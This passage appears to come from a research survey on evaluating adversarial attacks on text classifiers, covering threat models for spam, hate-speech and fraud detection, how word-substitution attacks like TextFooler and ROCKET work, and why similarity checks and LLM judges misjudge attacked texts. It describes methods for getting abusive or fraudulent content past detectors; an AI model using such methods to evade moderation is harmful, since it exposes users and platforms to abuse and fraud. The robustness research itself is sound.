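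The case for requiring unnoticed changes is much weaker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this research began with the discovery that tiny changes to images could fool neural networks, and it had no security motive. Later papers presented the same small changes as a security threat.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a large border to get past a copyright detector. Viewers will notice the change, but they also want the stream to evade detection. Morris and colleagues give a similar example with illegal PDFs, whose readers don't mind alterations that leave the meaning intact.

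Attackers may still prefer subtle changes, which can give them deniability or delay their discovery. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, but point out that an attacker who can't find a subtle change may succeed with an obvious one. A test that allows only subtle changes would therefore miss attacks that work.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, adds that research on small changes can be worthwhile as basic research on neural networks. That seems right, and it justifies using small perturbation sets as a scientific tool, but it doesn't show that attackers will stay inside them. *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* says that experts usually know this distinction, while people in media and policy often miss it.

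Chen and colleagues apply the argument to text. An attacker who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and still be understood, so fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries come first. Keeping the changes small and the writing good comes second. Chen and colleagues' attack, ROCKET, uses crude tricks such as putting spaces inside words, swapping letters and adding harmless words.

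ROCKET attacks abusive posts by adding the word "peace" 180 times to each. On a collection of tweets averaging 14 words, it changed 1,083 characters per tweet, 1,080 of which were the repeated "peace" and its spaces. Any reader would notice this, yet annotators gave ROCKET's altered abusive posts 1.98 out of 2 for keeping the abusive meaning. BERT-Attack changed about 22 characters per tweet and scored 0.35. An edit budget or a ban on noticeable changes would have excluded ROCKET even though it preserved the meaning, and might have allowed BERT-Attack, which mostly destroyed it.

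The main objection is that people often read what gets past a filter. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the examples of fake reviews, which fail if readers dismiss them as computer-generated, and phishing emails, whose recipients have learned to look for bad writing. Chen and colleagues concede much of this, saying that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Whether every test should require naturalness is still disputed.

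Dyrmishi and colleagues come close to saying that any malicious text aimed at people, including hate speech, must look unaltered. This is hard to defend, because an insult can work even if it looks altered, as long as readers understand it. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post on their study, replies that visibly altered abuse won't convince moderators. But a moderator who understands the abuse would presumably remove it even if it looked unaltered. Visible changes hurt the attacker only if they draw attention to a post that no moderator would otherwise have checked.

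### Four uses and their readers

To choose constraints for a particular test, one can ask who will read the input and what has to survive the change:

| Use | Who reads the input | What must survive | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | The recipient | An advert or a working link | Still spam; for phishing, also non-suspicious |
| Hate-speech moderation | The target, other users, perhaps a moderator | The abusive message | Same abusive meaning |
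| Typing-error test | Whoever the writer is addressing | What the writer meant | Still legible, same label |
| Fraud graph | Detection software, then analysts who review flagged cases | The fraudulent activity | Still fraud, and hard for the defender to detect |

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must preserve one particular item, such as a video of a boxing match, from those who only need some item with the right content, such as any advert for their product. Spammers may be in the second group, in which case they can write a new message from scratch. A test that swaps a few words in an existing spam email therefore covers only a small part of what they can do, however large its perturbation budget.

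For moderation, the ways people have been seen to alter text are a good guide to which changes a test should allow. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings from text people had written, instead of guessing how people might disguise words. But such a collection can't include a trick that nobody has used yet.

A typing-error test has no attacker, so nobody is trying to hide the changes. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) includes natural errors such as "Adversarial attacs rae harmless", and limits spelling changes by requiring that ordinary people can still decipher the text. The worst case also matters less, because an attacker could search for the one rare combination of typos that fools a classifier, but most users will never type it.

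In fraud graphs, unlike the citation examples, an account's correct label depends on what its owner did, so adding neighbours doesn't change it. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates gangs behind spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. The attackers can add nodes and connect them to the graph, but can't rewrite existing links, which would take privileged access. The existing fraud accounts therefore meet the label requirement automatically, and an evaluation only needs to check whether the defender would detect the additions.

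For graphs, "unnoticed" needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the graph looks to a person. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls visual similarity between graphs vague and subjective, and defines noticeability by a numerical measure that a defender could compute. A change that passes such a check may still alter the correct labels. *AHSG* (2024) observes that an attack can respect limits on node degrees and still disrupt what it calls the graph's primary semantics.

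A fraudster may not need to change the predicted label. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack that could lower a fraud score from 99% to 60%. The classifier still labels the account fraudulent, so f(x′) = f(x) holds, but automated systems are less able to act on the score and more cases need manual review. Testing for this threat would require measuring the score as well as the label.

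### When the correct label is unclear

Some texts are ambiguous before anyone alters them. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave unaltered reviews the dataset's label only 88.78% of the time. A tester who attributes every disagreement over altered texts to the attack will therefore overstate how many labels it changed. Readers can also suspect that an unaltered text has been changed. Tonni and colleagues show a film review by a human author that five of ten readers thought a computer had altered, and the readers split evenly over the attacked version too. A rule that rejects any text suspected by half its readers would therefore reject the original.

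When annotators disagree, researchers must also choose how to combine their answers. Chen and colleagues asked three people to score each altered text 2 if the attacker's meaning was intact, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was lost. They took a vote on each text and averaged the results. An average of 1 could mean that every text was ambiguous, or that half kept the attacker's meaning and half lost it. A vote makes sense if the correct label is whatever most readers would say, but it makes less sense for phishing, where an email may succeed even if it fools only one recipient in a hundred.

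For some tasks, the wording doesn't determine the label. Chen and colleagues include a dataset in which the label records whether Amazon had verified a review, and another that separates computer-generated reviews from originals. Rewording a review can't change whether its author bought the product. Any edit preserves the label, even one that turns the review into gibberish, so requiring the label to stay the same rules out no edits, and the tester needs another constraint.

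Work on detecting machine-written text judges altered text by whether it preserves the original content. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) requires the altered text to keep its meaning and stay readable. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) scores rewritten abstracts for added and omitted information, partly because a rewrite could otherwise evade the detector by leaving out most of the original.

Editing can also make labels based on origin unclear. If a program replaces half the words in a human-written review, the result may no longer count as human-written. *Iron Sharpens Iron* avoids this problem by assuming that attackers edit only machine-written text. But it is still unclear what to call a machine-written text after a person has rewritten every sentence.

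Typing errors raise a similar problem about intent. Suppose someone means to write "this film is not worth seeing" but types "now" for "not". The sentence becomes positive even though the writer's verdict is negative. A human reader with no other information would mistake the writer's verdict, so it seems unfair to count the same mistake against a classifier. The typing-error test should leave such cases out or score them by what a reader could infer.

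### One standard or several

The argument for a common standard is that attacks are otherwise hard to compare. Morris and colleagues warn that a higher success rate may reflect looser constraints instead of a better search. *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit, addresses this by splitting every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method, so researchers can vary one part and hold the others fixed. A common standard would also make it harder for researchers to pick whichever constraints make a new attack look best.

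Any single set of constraints, however, would be wrong for some uses. One that required non-suspicion would discard the posts with 180 repetitions of "peace", though they got past the classifier with their abuse intact, while one without that requirement would count phishing emails that no one would believe. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences against small image changes seem not to carry over to other kinds of attack, so success on a convenient standard may be weak evidence of robustness to the threats that matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to name the system they have in mind and justify their criteria for it, and Morris and colleagues accept that some contexts need fewer constraints.

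Researchers can reconcile these positions by sharing definitions and measures of each property, and letting the intended use determine which properties an altered text must have. Only attacks compared for the same use would still need identical constraints. Whatever the use, evaluators need to know the correct label.

*S1-Evo* (2026) checks the label separately from the meaning. Its attack adds misleading content to an input, so requiring identical meaning would make little sense. Its audit instead asked language models whether the correct answer had changed under the rules of the task, and on average they judged it unchanged in 96.75% of cases.

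Other recent work keeps the older criteria. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it preserves the original meaning. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the security tasks that Chen and colleagues assembled, including spam and toxicity, but measures the quality of altered texts by similarity to the original, fluency and added grammatical errors. Chen and colleagues had considered fluency and grammar secondary for these tasks.

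## Automatic checks of meaning in text

An attack on a text classifier can produce thousands of altered texts, more than people could read, so a program has to judge which ones keep the original meaning. That program is usually a language model or something built from one, and it makes mistakes. Because the attack keeps the texts that pass this check and fool the classifier, it tends to select texts whose meaning has changed but which the program wrongly passed.

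### The steps of a word-substitution attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that produced the "sappy motorbike" review. Most word-substitution attacks follow the same pattern. Suppose the classifier gives the input "a gripping film from start to finish" a score of 0.90 for the positive class.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn and measures how far the score for the correct class falls:

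importance of a word = score with the word − score without it

If the score without "gripping" is 0.55, the word has an importance of 0.35. When a deletion changes the predicted class, the importance also includes the rise in the new class's score. The attack skips very common words such as "the" and starts with the most important remaining word.

The candidates come from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words so that related words lie close together. Closeness means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler takes the 50 words closest to "gripping", discards any below a similarity threshold, and keeps those with the same part of speech. Its embeddings are "counter-fitted", which means they were adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

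TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the text and runs the old and new versions through the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole passage into one list of numbers. If the two lists are too far apart, TextFooler rejects the candidate. If any of the candidates left change the classifier's prediction, the attack picks the one of these with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's score for the original label and moves on to the next word.

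Some attacks also check grammar. TextFooler-Adj, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, rejects a word swap if the grammar checker LanguageTool finds a new error.

### Thresholds that are hard to compare

Other attacks use different candidates and different thresholds. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word senses. BAE hides the word and takes BERT's predictions for the gap, while BERT-Attack leaves the word in place and takes BERT's predictions for that position. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list these settings, although they describe the BAE and BERT-Attack methods the other way round:

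| Attack | Candidates per word | Lowest word similarity | Lowest sentence similarity | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms | None | None | None |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest embeddings | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15 words around the swap |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions | None | 0.7 or less, depending on the dataset | Whole text |
| BAE | BERT's top predictions | None | 0.936 | 15 words around the swap |
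| TextFooler-Adj | 50 nearest embeddings | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15 words around the swap |

Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's word-similarity threshold as 0.7 instead of 0.5, so two studies that both report "TextFooler" results may have allowed different substitutions.

The figure of 0.878 comes from a bug in TextFooler's code, which a comment in TextAttack's code explains. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two embeddings in radians. TextFooler's threshold was 0.5, but its code left out the division by π, so it required 1 − θ ≥ 0.5 and permitted angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. That angle corresponds to a correct angular similarity of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.841 and a cosine similarity of cos(0.5) = 0.878. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have permitted angles up to 90 degrees and excluded almost nothing, so the bug made the check much stricter.

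The error may also affect published results. Jin and colleagues report a seemingly very low average similarity of 0.57 between news items and their attacked versions. If the same code produced that figure, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.91.

The strictness of a similarity threshold also depends on how much text the encoder compares. One new word changes a 15-word window more than a 200-word review, so BERT-Attack's 0.7 on the whole text is looser than BAE's 0.936 on a window by more than the difference between the two numbers. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the similarity check for texts shorter than the window, such as a 14-word review.

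The check also depends on which earlier version of the text the encoder compares with the new one. BAE uses the version just before the latest swap, so several swaps close together can each pass even if the final text is far from the original. Sources differ on TextFooler. Chiang and Lee list a comparison with the original, while TextAttack's code compares with the previous version. Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original in their text but with the previous version in their pseudocode.

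### How many of the swaps are synonyms

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the PWWS attack pools the lists for all senses. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. PWWS can also use "urge" or "advocate", which are synonyms of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something, so it can produce "I highly urge it".

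Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items with which PWWS fooled BERT. PWWS replaced 26,600 words in these items, but only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

A program assigned the word senses, and its errors carry over into these figures. A wrong sense also doesn't always change the label. In a news item about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos". "Cosmos" is a bad synonym here, but the item is still world news. The 75.4% is therefore evidence about lost meaning and doesn't measure how many labels changed.

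The other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and generated 30 candidates for each by three methods. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each group on average:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
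| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column overstates the number of bad candidates because it includes any good replacement that WordNet doesn't list, and nobody rated those words by hand. But the attacked texts suggest that many are bad. For example, in a news item about a private space flight, TextFooler changed "its manned rocket" to "its desolate bomb".

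With candidates like these, an attack relies mainly on its checks to filter out bad substitutions. Chiang and Lee tested how well the word-similarity check separates valid substitutes, meaning synonyms in the right sense, from other words. At any given threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are valid, and recall is the share of valid words that the check accepts. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect check and about 0.5 for random guessing when half the words are valid.

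The area was 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, only slightly better than guessing. It was 0.980 against antonyms, which the embeddings were designed to keep apart, and at least 0.900 against random words. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, which is worse than guessing. A form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a synonym such as "commend" is, so raising the threshold removes real synonyms first.

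For the sentence check, they replaced one to ten words in a news item with words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words, and measured the encoder's similarity to the original. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms. Even random common words kept similarity at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use thresholds of around 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid swaps overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them, and other encoders gave similar results. This is a serious problem for BERT-Attack and BAE, because BERT's suggested replacements sometimes include antonyms and neither attack has a word-similarity check to remove them.

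The grammar check also missed most of the errors in a test by Chiang and Lee. They took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and altered the verbs by a rule that always makes a sentence ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors, or about 22% of them. This helps explain why TextFooler-Adj often changes only the form of a verb. Its strict similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool misses most of the resulting errors.

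Researchers still rely on the older assumption that TextFooler replaces words with synonyms that preserve the original meaning. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how people and models rate long answers, describes the replacements this way when it uses TextFooler to test rating models.

### Why attacks find the checker's mistakes

A checker can judge most words correctly and still accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose that one of 50 candidate replacements is a true synonym, and the checker accepts it along with 10% of the other 49. About six candidates pass, and five of them are wrong. The attack then searches these for one that changes the classifier's prediction, which again favours the wrong ones, because replacing "gripping" with "tiresome", for example, should change the prediction.

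Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, show how little the usual scores reveal about this. They measured five attacks with the Universal Sentence Encoder and with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's embeddings. They then had GPT-4 judge whether each altered text kept its meaning:

| Attack | Success rate | BERTScore | Encoder similarity | Success rate after GPT-4's check |
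|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 95.7 | 86.1 | 39.7% |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3% | 95.3 | 85.8 | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 94.7 | 86.3 | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 96.0 | 86.5 | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 95.1 | 86.9 | 13.3% |

The similarity scores are nearly identical for all five attacks, although the success rate after the check differs by a factor of three. BAE has the highest encoder similarity and the lowest success rate after the check. (Human judges put BAE even lower, at 11.7%.)

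A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that an attack preserved meaning, especially if the attack used the same encoder to choose its words. Any attack with a similarity threshold will produce texts that score above it, whether or not they mean the same as the originals.

### How far a small change in similarity can move a classifier

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes the mismatch between the two models geometrically. An edit moves the text in both the similarity model's embedding space and the classifier's internal representation. The attacker wants to move it as far as possible in the classifier's representation while moving it by at most η in the similarity model's space. If the similarity model's embeddings have length 1, a distance of η corresponds to a cosine of 1 − η²/2, so TextFooler's cosine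 threshold of 0.878 allows a distance of about 0.49.

For small edits, we can treat both movements as linear. Suppose an edit has two components, u₁ and u₂. One unit of u₁ moves each model by 1. One unit of u₂ moves the similarity model by only 0.2 but the classifier by 2. In each model the two movements are at right angles, so with a budget of η = 0.1 the attacker's problem is:

maximise u₁² + 4u₂², subject to u₁² + 0.04u₂² ≤ 0.01

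If the attacker uses only u₁, u₁ can be at most 0.1, which moves the classifier's representation by 0.1. If the attacker uses only u₂, u₂ can reach 0.5, which moves the representation by 1. Using only u₂ is the attacker's best option, and it moves the representation ten times as far with the same budget.

In general, a matrix A describes how edits move the classifier, and a matrix B describes how they move the similarity model. The largest movement of the classifier is η√λ, where λ, the top generalised eigenvalue, is the largest value of uᵀAu / uᵀBu over all edits u. In the example, λ is 4/0.04 = 100, so the largest movement is 0.1 × √100 = 1.

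A large movement changes the prediction only if it goes towards the boundary between two classes. Suppose the boundary is 0.6 away. The attacker can cross it if it lies in the direction in which u₂ moves the text. If it lies in the direction of u₁ instead, the attacker can get only 0.1 closer, and the prediction stays the same even though λ is still 100.

If the similarity model moves by only 0.02 per unit along u₂ instead of 0.2, the classifier's largest movement rises from 1 to 10. If the similarity model doesn't respond to u₂ at all, the linear model sets no limit on the classifier's movement, and lowering η doesn't help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle such cases by removing the directions the similarity model doesn't respond to or by adding a small constant to B. This makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the similarity model any more sensitive to those directions.

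A large λ also doesn't show whether the classifier or the similarity model is at fault. If u₂ replaces "gripping" with a synonym, the classifier is too sensitive. If the replacement is "tiresome", the classifier's output should change, and the similarity model has failed to detect a change of meaning. The theory can't distinguish these cases because it uses the similarity model as the measure of meaning.

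Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial text, with Sentence-BERT as the similarity model. In the version based on generated paraphrases, the linear calculation predicted that the attacker could change the classifier's prediction for up to 97% of 185 sentences. The actual paraphrases, typically about 35 per sentence, changed it for at most 39%. The gap arises partly because 35 paraphrases cover few of the possible directions and partly because the linear approximation overstates the effect of larger edits. The theory explains well how a similarity limit can fail, but it poorly estimates how often real attacks succeed.

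### New words and perplexity

Spelling changes risk turning one word into another. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and processes text for image generators. With two character edits, their attack turned a "grizzly bear" into a "grizzly beer" and a "stop sign" into a "shop sign". An image generator that draws a shop sign from the edited caption has followed it correctly.

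One automatic check, adopted from earlier work on image generation, forbids edits that create a new English word. The program accepts an edit only if the altered caption has fewer English words than the original. This would block the change from "now" to "not" that reversed a review earlier, because the number of English words stays the same.

The rule depends on its dictionary, which lacked "grads" and "smurf", so the attack could still turn "grass" into "grads" and "surf board" into "smurf board". Because the rule counts English words, it also allows the attack to delete the space in "not able", which replaces two English words with one but creates a new word, "notable". The rule also rejects harmless errors that people often make, such as "better then expected".

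The rule clearly helped in training. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder on edits without the rule, its accuracy on a standard set of images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, but with the rule it fell only to 72.6%. Training without the rule gave slightly higher robust accuracy on news items (66.3% against 63.2%). However, that test allowed edits that create new words, so some of the advantage may come from ignoring edits that change the meaning.

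For fluency, the usual measure is perplexity, which says how improbable a language model finds a text. For n words it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists a perplexity limit among the constraints of a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and such limits are still in use. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered the abstracts of scientific papers to test whether language-model reviewers would change their scores. They kept an altered abstract only if its perplexity was at most 1.2 times the original's and its similarity to the original was at least 0.85, and they also had people check the results.

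Because perplexity is an average over words, a fixed limit on its relative increase is stricter for short texts. Suppose a swap makes one word a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In a 20-word text, perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(1/20) ≈ 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1.2. In a 200-word abstract the factor is only 1.035, so the limit allows up to five such swaps.

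Fluency is weak evidence that an edit preserves meaning, so a perplexity limit would probably also accept the change from "now" to "not". One of the alterations to abstracts exaggerated the paper's contribution. An exaggerated abstract can be fluent and similar to the original but make different claims, so a change in a reviewer's score may be justified.

Guo and colleagues measured the perplexity of attacked texts with GPT-2, an older language model, and had GPT-4o label them. News items altered by the attack HLA had an average perplexity of 678, and GPT-4o still gave 79% of them their original label. Film reviews altered by Guo and colleagues' own attack were much more fluent, with a perplexity of 209, but GPT-4o gave only 66% of them their original label. The topic of a news item is probably easier to recognise despite clumsy wording than the verdict of a short review.

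### Language models as judges of label and meaning

A language model can check an altered text as a label judge, which classifies the text without the original, or as a meaning judge, which compares the two. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a label judge. It correctly labeled 91.5% of unaltered film reviews and 61% to 66% of attacked ones, depending on the attack.

The drop could mean that the attacks changed the labels or that they fooled the judge. The judge could have been fooled, since Guo and colleagues also attacked a smaller model in the GPT-4o family and changed its answer on 72% of the film reviews. But human volunteers who labelled a similar sample came within about four points of GPT-4o for every attack, which suggests that most of the drop came from changed labels.

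Studies of how well people or models judge whether altered text keeps its meaning often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two raters agree on 82% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model made this judgment on 150 examples. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. The model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

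Results on related tasks are similar. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) used a judge to score how similar five answers to a question were in meaning. The judge's score matched the experts' agreed score exactly in 66% of cases and was within one point of it in 91%. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a judge of grammar and meaning matched human labels 80.9% of the time, but a second judge model matched the first only 73.4% of the time.

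A judge with this level of agreement can still distort a result when few altered texts are valid. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacked texts keep their meaning and the judge is right 82% of the time on both valid and invalid texts. It accepts 82 of the valid texts and 162 of the invalid ones, so an evaluator would report that 24% kept their meaning when the true figure is 10%.

Some agreement figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores on a scale of one to five were within one point of people's scores 99% of the time. When they later scored attacked news items with a model trained on GPT-4's judgements, the average for each attack on BERT was below two. If most scores are one or two, even careless raters will usually be within a point of each other.

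The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the score a text needs to pass. For TextFooler's attacks on BERT with the same news items, Zhou and colleagues found a success rate of 23.3% when the minimum score was two and 5.9% when it was three. A cut-off chosen for one judge may not suit another. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) ran five judge set-ups on the same 3,200 model answers. The set-ups ranked the groups of answers almost identically, but with the same cut-off for incoherence, the share of answers they flagged ranged from 0.03% to 7.16%.

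*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. For an attack evaluation, the annotators should rate attacked texts, because a model that judges ordinary paraphrases well may do worse on texts that an attack's search has selected.

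The judge's errors matter most when the attack itself uses the judge. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model on about 12,000 of GPT-4's judgements and let attacks use it to reject candidates during the search. The model is probably a better filter than sentence similarity, but the attack then selects texts that the model accepts, including those it wrongly accepts. To measure how many of the final texts kept their meaning, an evaluator needs a judge that the search never used.

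## What human readers say about attacked texts

People can judge attacked texts independently because the attack did not search for texts that people would misjudge. But studies with human readers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they differ in what they showed readers, what they asked and how they turned the answers into a percentage. One study estimates that at least 96% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning, while in another, readers gave 72% of attacked texts their original label.

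### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues that repeatedly mutates and recombines altered texts. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. For each text, they collected ten answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Workers saw the original and attacked texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

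TextFooler's average rating was 3.28 and GeneticAttack's was 2.70. Both are below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. The averages don't show how many texts reached 4, and the workers often disagreed: only about half chose the most common answer for a text. The two averages are also only roughly comparable, because TextFooler attacked BERT while GeneticAttack attacked an older kind of network.

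The wording of the question affects how people rate attacked texts. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues warn that this favours word-swap attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked about meaning, but many workers in a test run still agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit the same gap. The researchers added a note explaining the difference and rejected workers who still failed on such pairs.

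### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate one word swap at a time. The swaps came from four attacks on BERT, run on news items and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 swaps inside an 11-word window. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and a swap passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

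| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Swaps in context that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's score drops by more than a point when readers see the context. Hauser and colleagues infer that its synonyms are often related to the original word in a way that doesn't fit the context. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's count of wrong-sense synonyms.

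To get from swaps to texts, Hauser and colleagues count an attacked text as valid only if every swap in it passes. If a share p of swaps pass, independently of each other, then a text with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ. For TextFooler this gives:

one swap: 24%

two swaps: 0.24² ≈ 6%

three swaps: 0.24³ ≈ 1.4%

Hauser and colleagues weight these probabilities by how many texts have each number of swaps, and estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. The figure is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of attacks fail comes from these estimates.

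Most of the texts had far more than three swaps. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, it replaced about 11 words per news item (24%) and about 7 per review (16%). Under the formula, such texts have almost no chance of being valid. Most of the 4% must therefore come from texts with one or two swaps, which made up 11% of the attacked news items and 26% of the attacked reviews.

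The independence assumption is doubtful, because some texts probably offer more good synonyms than others. If swaps passed 48% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of two-swap texts and 5.5% of three-swap texts would be valid. The three-swap figure is four times as high as under independence. In the extreme case, the swaps in a text either all pass or all fail, and 24% of texts are valid however many swaps they contain.

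The 24% of swaps that pass is an upper limit on the share of valid texts only if swaps are equally good in lightly and heavily changed texts. If one text has a single good swap and another has nine bad ones, 10% of the swaps pass but half of the texts are valid. The 24% also comes from only 100 swaps, so the true figure could easily be 16% or 32%, which would put the share of valid three-swap texts at 0.4% or 3.3%.

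Hauser and colleagues admit that the swaps aren't independent but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous. One reason they give is that three of the four attacks choose the last swap for its similarity to the original, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. This supports their argument for texts with two swaps. If the earlier swap passes 10% of the time and the last one 38%, the average is 24%, but both pass only 3.8% of the time. In a text with one swap, however, that swap is also the last, so it would pass 38% of the time instead of 24%. Texts with one swap supply much of the 4%, so the estimate could be too low.

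Their other reason is that readers probably judge several changes together more harshly than each change alone. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The exact figure of 96% is therefore poorly supported, although it is hard to find assumptions under which most of TextFooler's texts would pass.

### Asking for the label

A text can fail this test and still keep its label. In one attack listed by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" in a film review to "some clever smithereens." The new phrase is nonsense, but the review's verdict on the film is the same.

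Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people to label film and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words as positive or negative. They altered some of the reviews using nine word-swap attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant labelled five attacked and five untouched texts in mixed order, without seeing two versions of the same text. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 71.86% of attacked texts and 88.78% of untouched ones.

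The 28% of answers that differed from the original label include the readers' usual disagreement with the dataset, which was 11% on untouched texts. The attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points. We can estimate the share d of attacked texts whose correct label really changed if we assume that readers err equally often on both kinds of text:

0.7186 = (1 − d) × 0.8878 + d × 0.1122

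The last term covers readers who misjudge a changed text and so give it the original label. Solving the equation gives d ≈ 22%.

But attacks can also make a text so unclear that readers have to guess. Participants rated the clarity of attacked texts at 2.60 out of 4, against 3.44 for untouched ones. If the attacks never reversed a label and only made readers guess at random on some texts, about 44% of texts would have to be affected to produce the same result. We can't determine from the labels alone whether the attacks reversed labels, made texts unclear, or did some of each.

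The average also hides large differences between attacks. Participants saw other attacked texts next to their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). In the table, FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack:

| Attack | Kept the original label | Meaning preserved, out of 4 | Looked computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
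| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |

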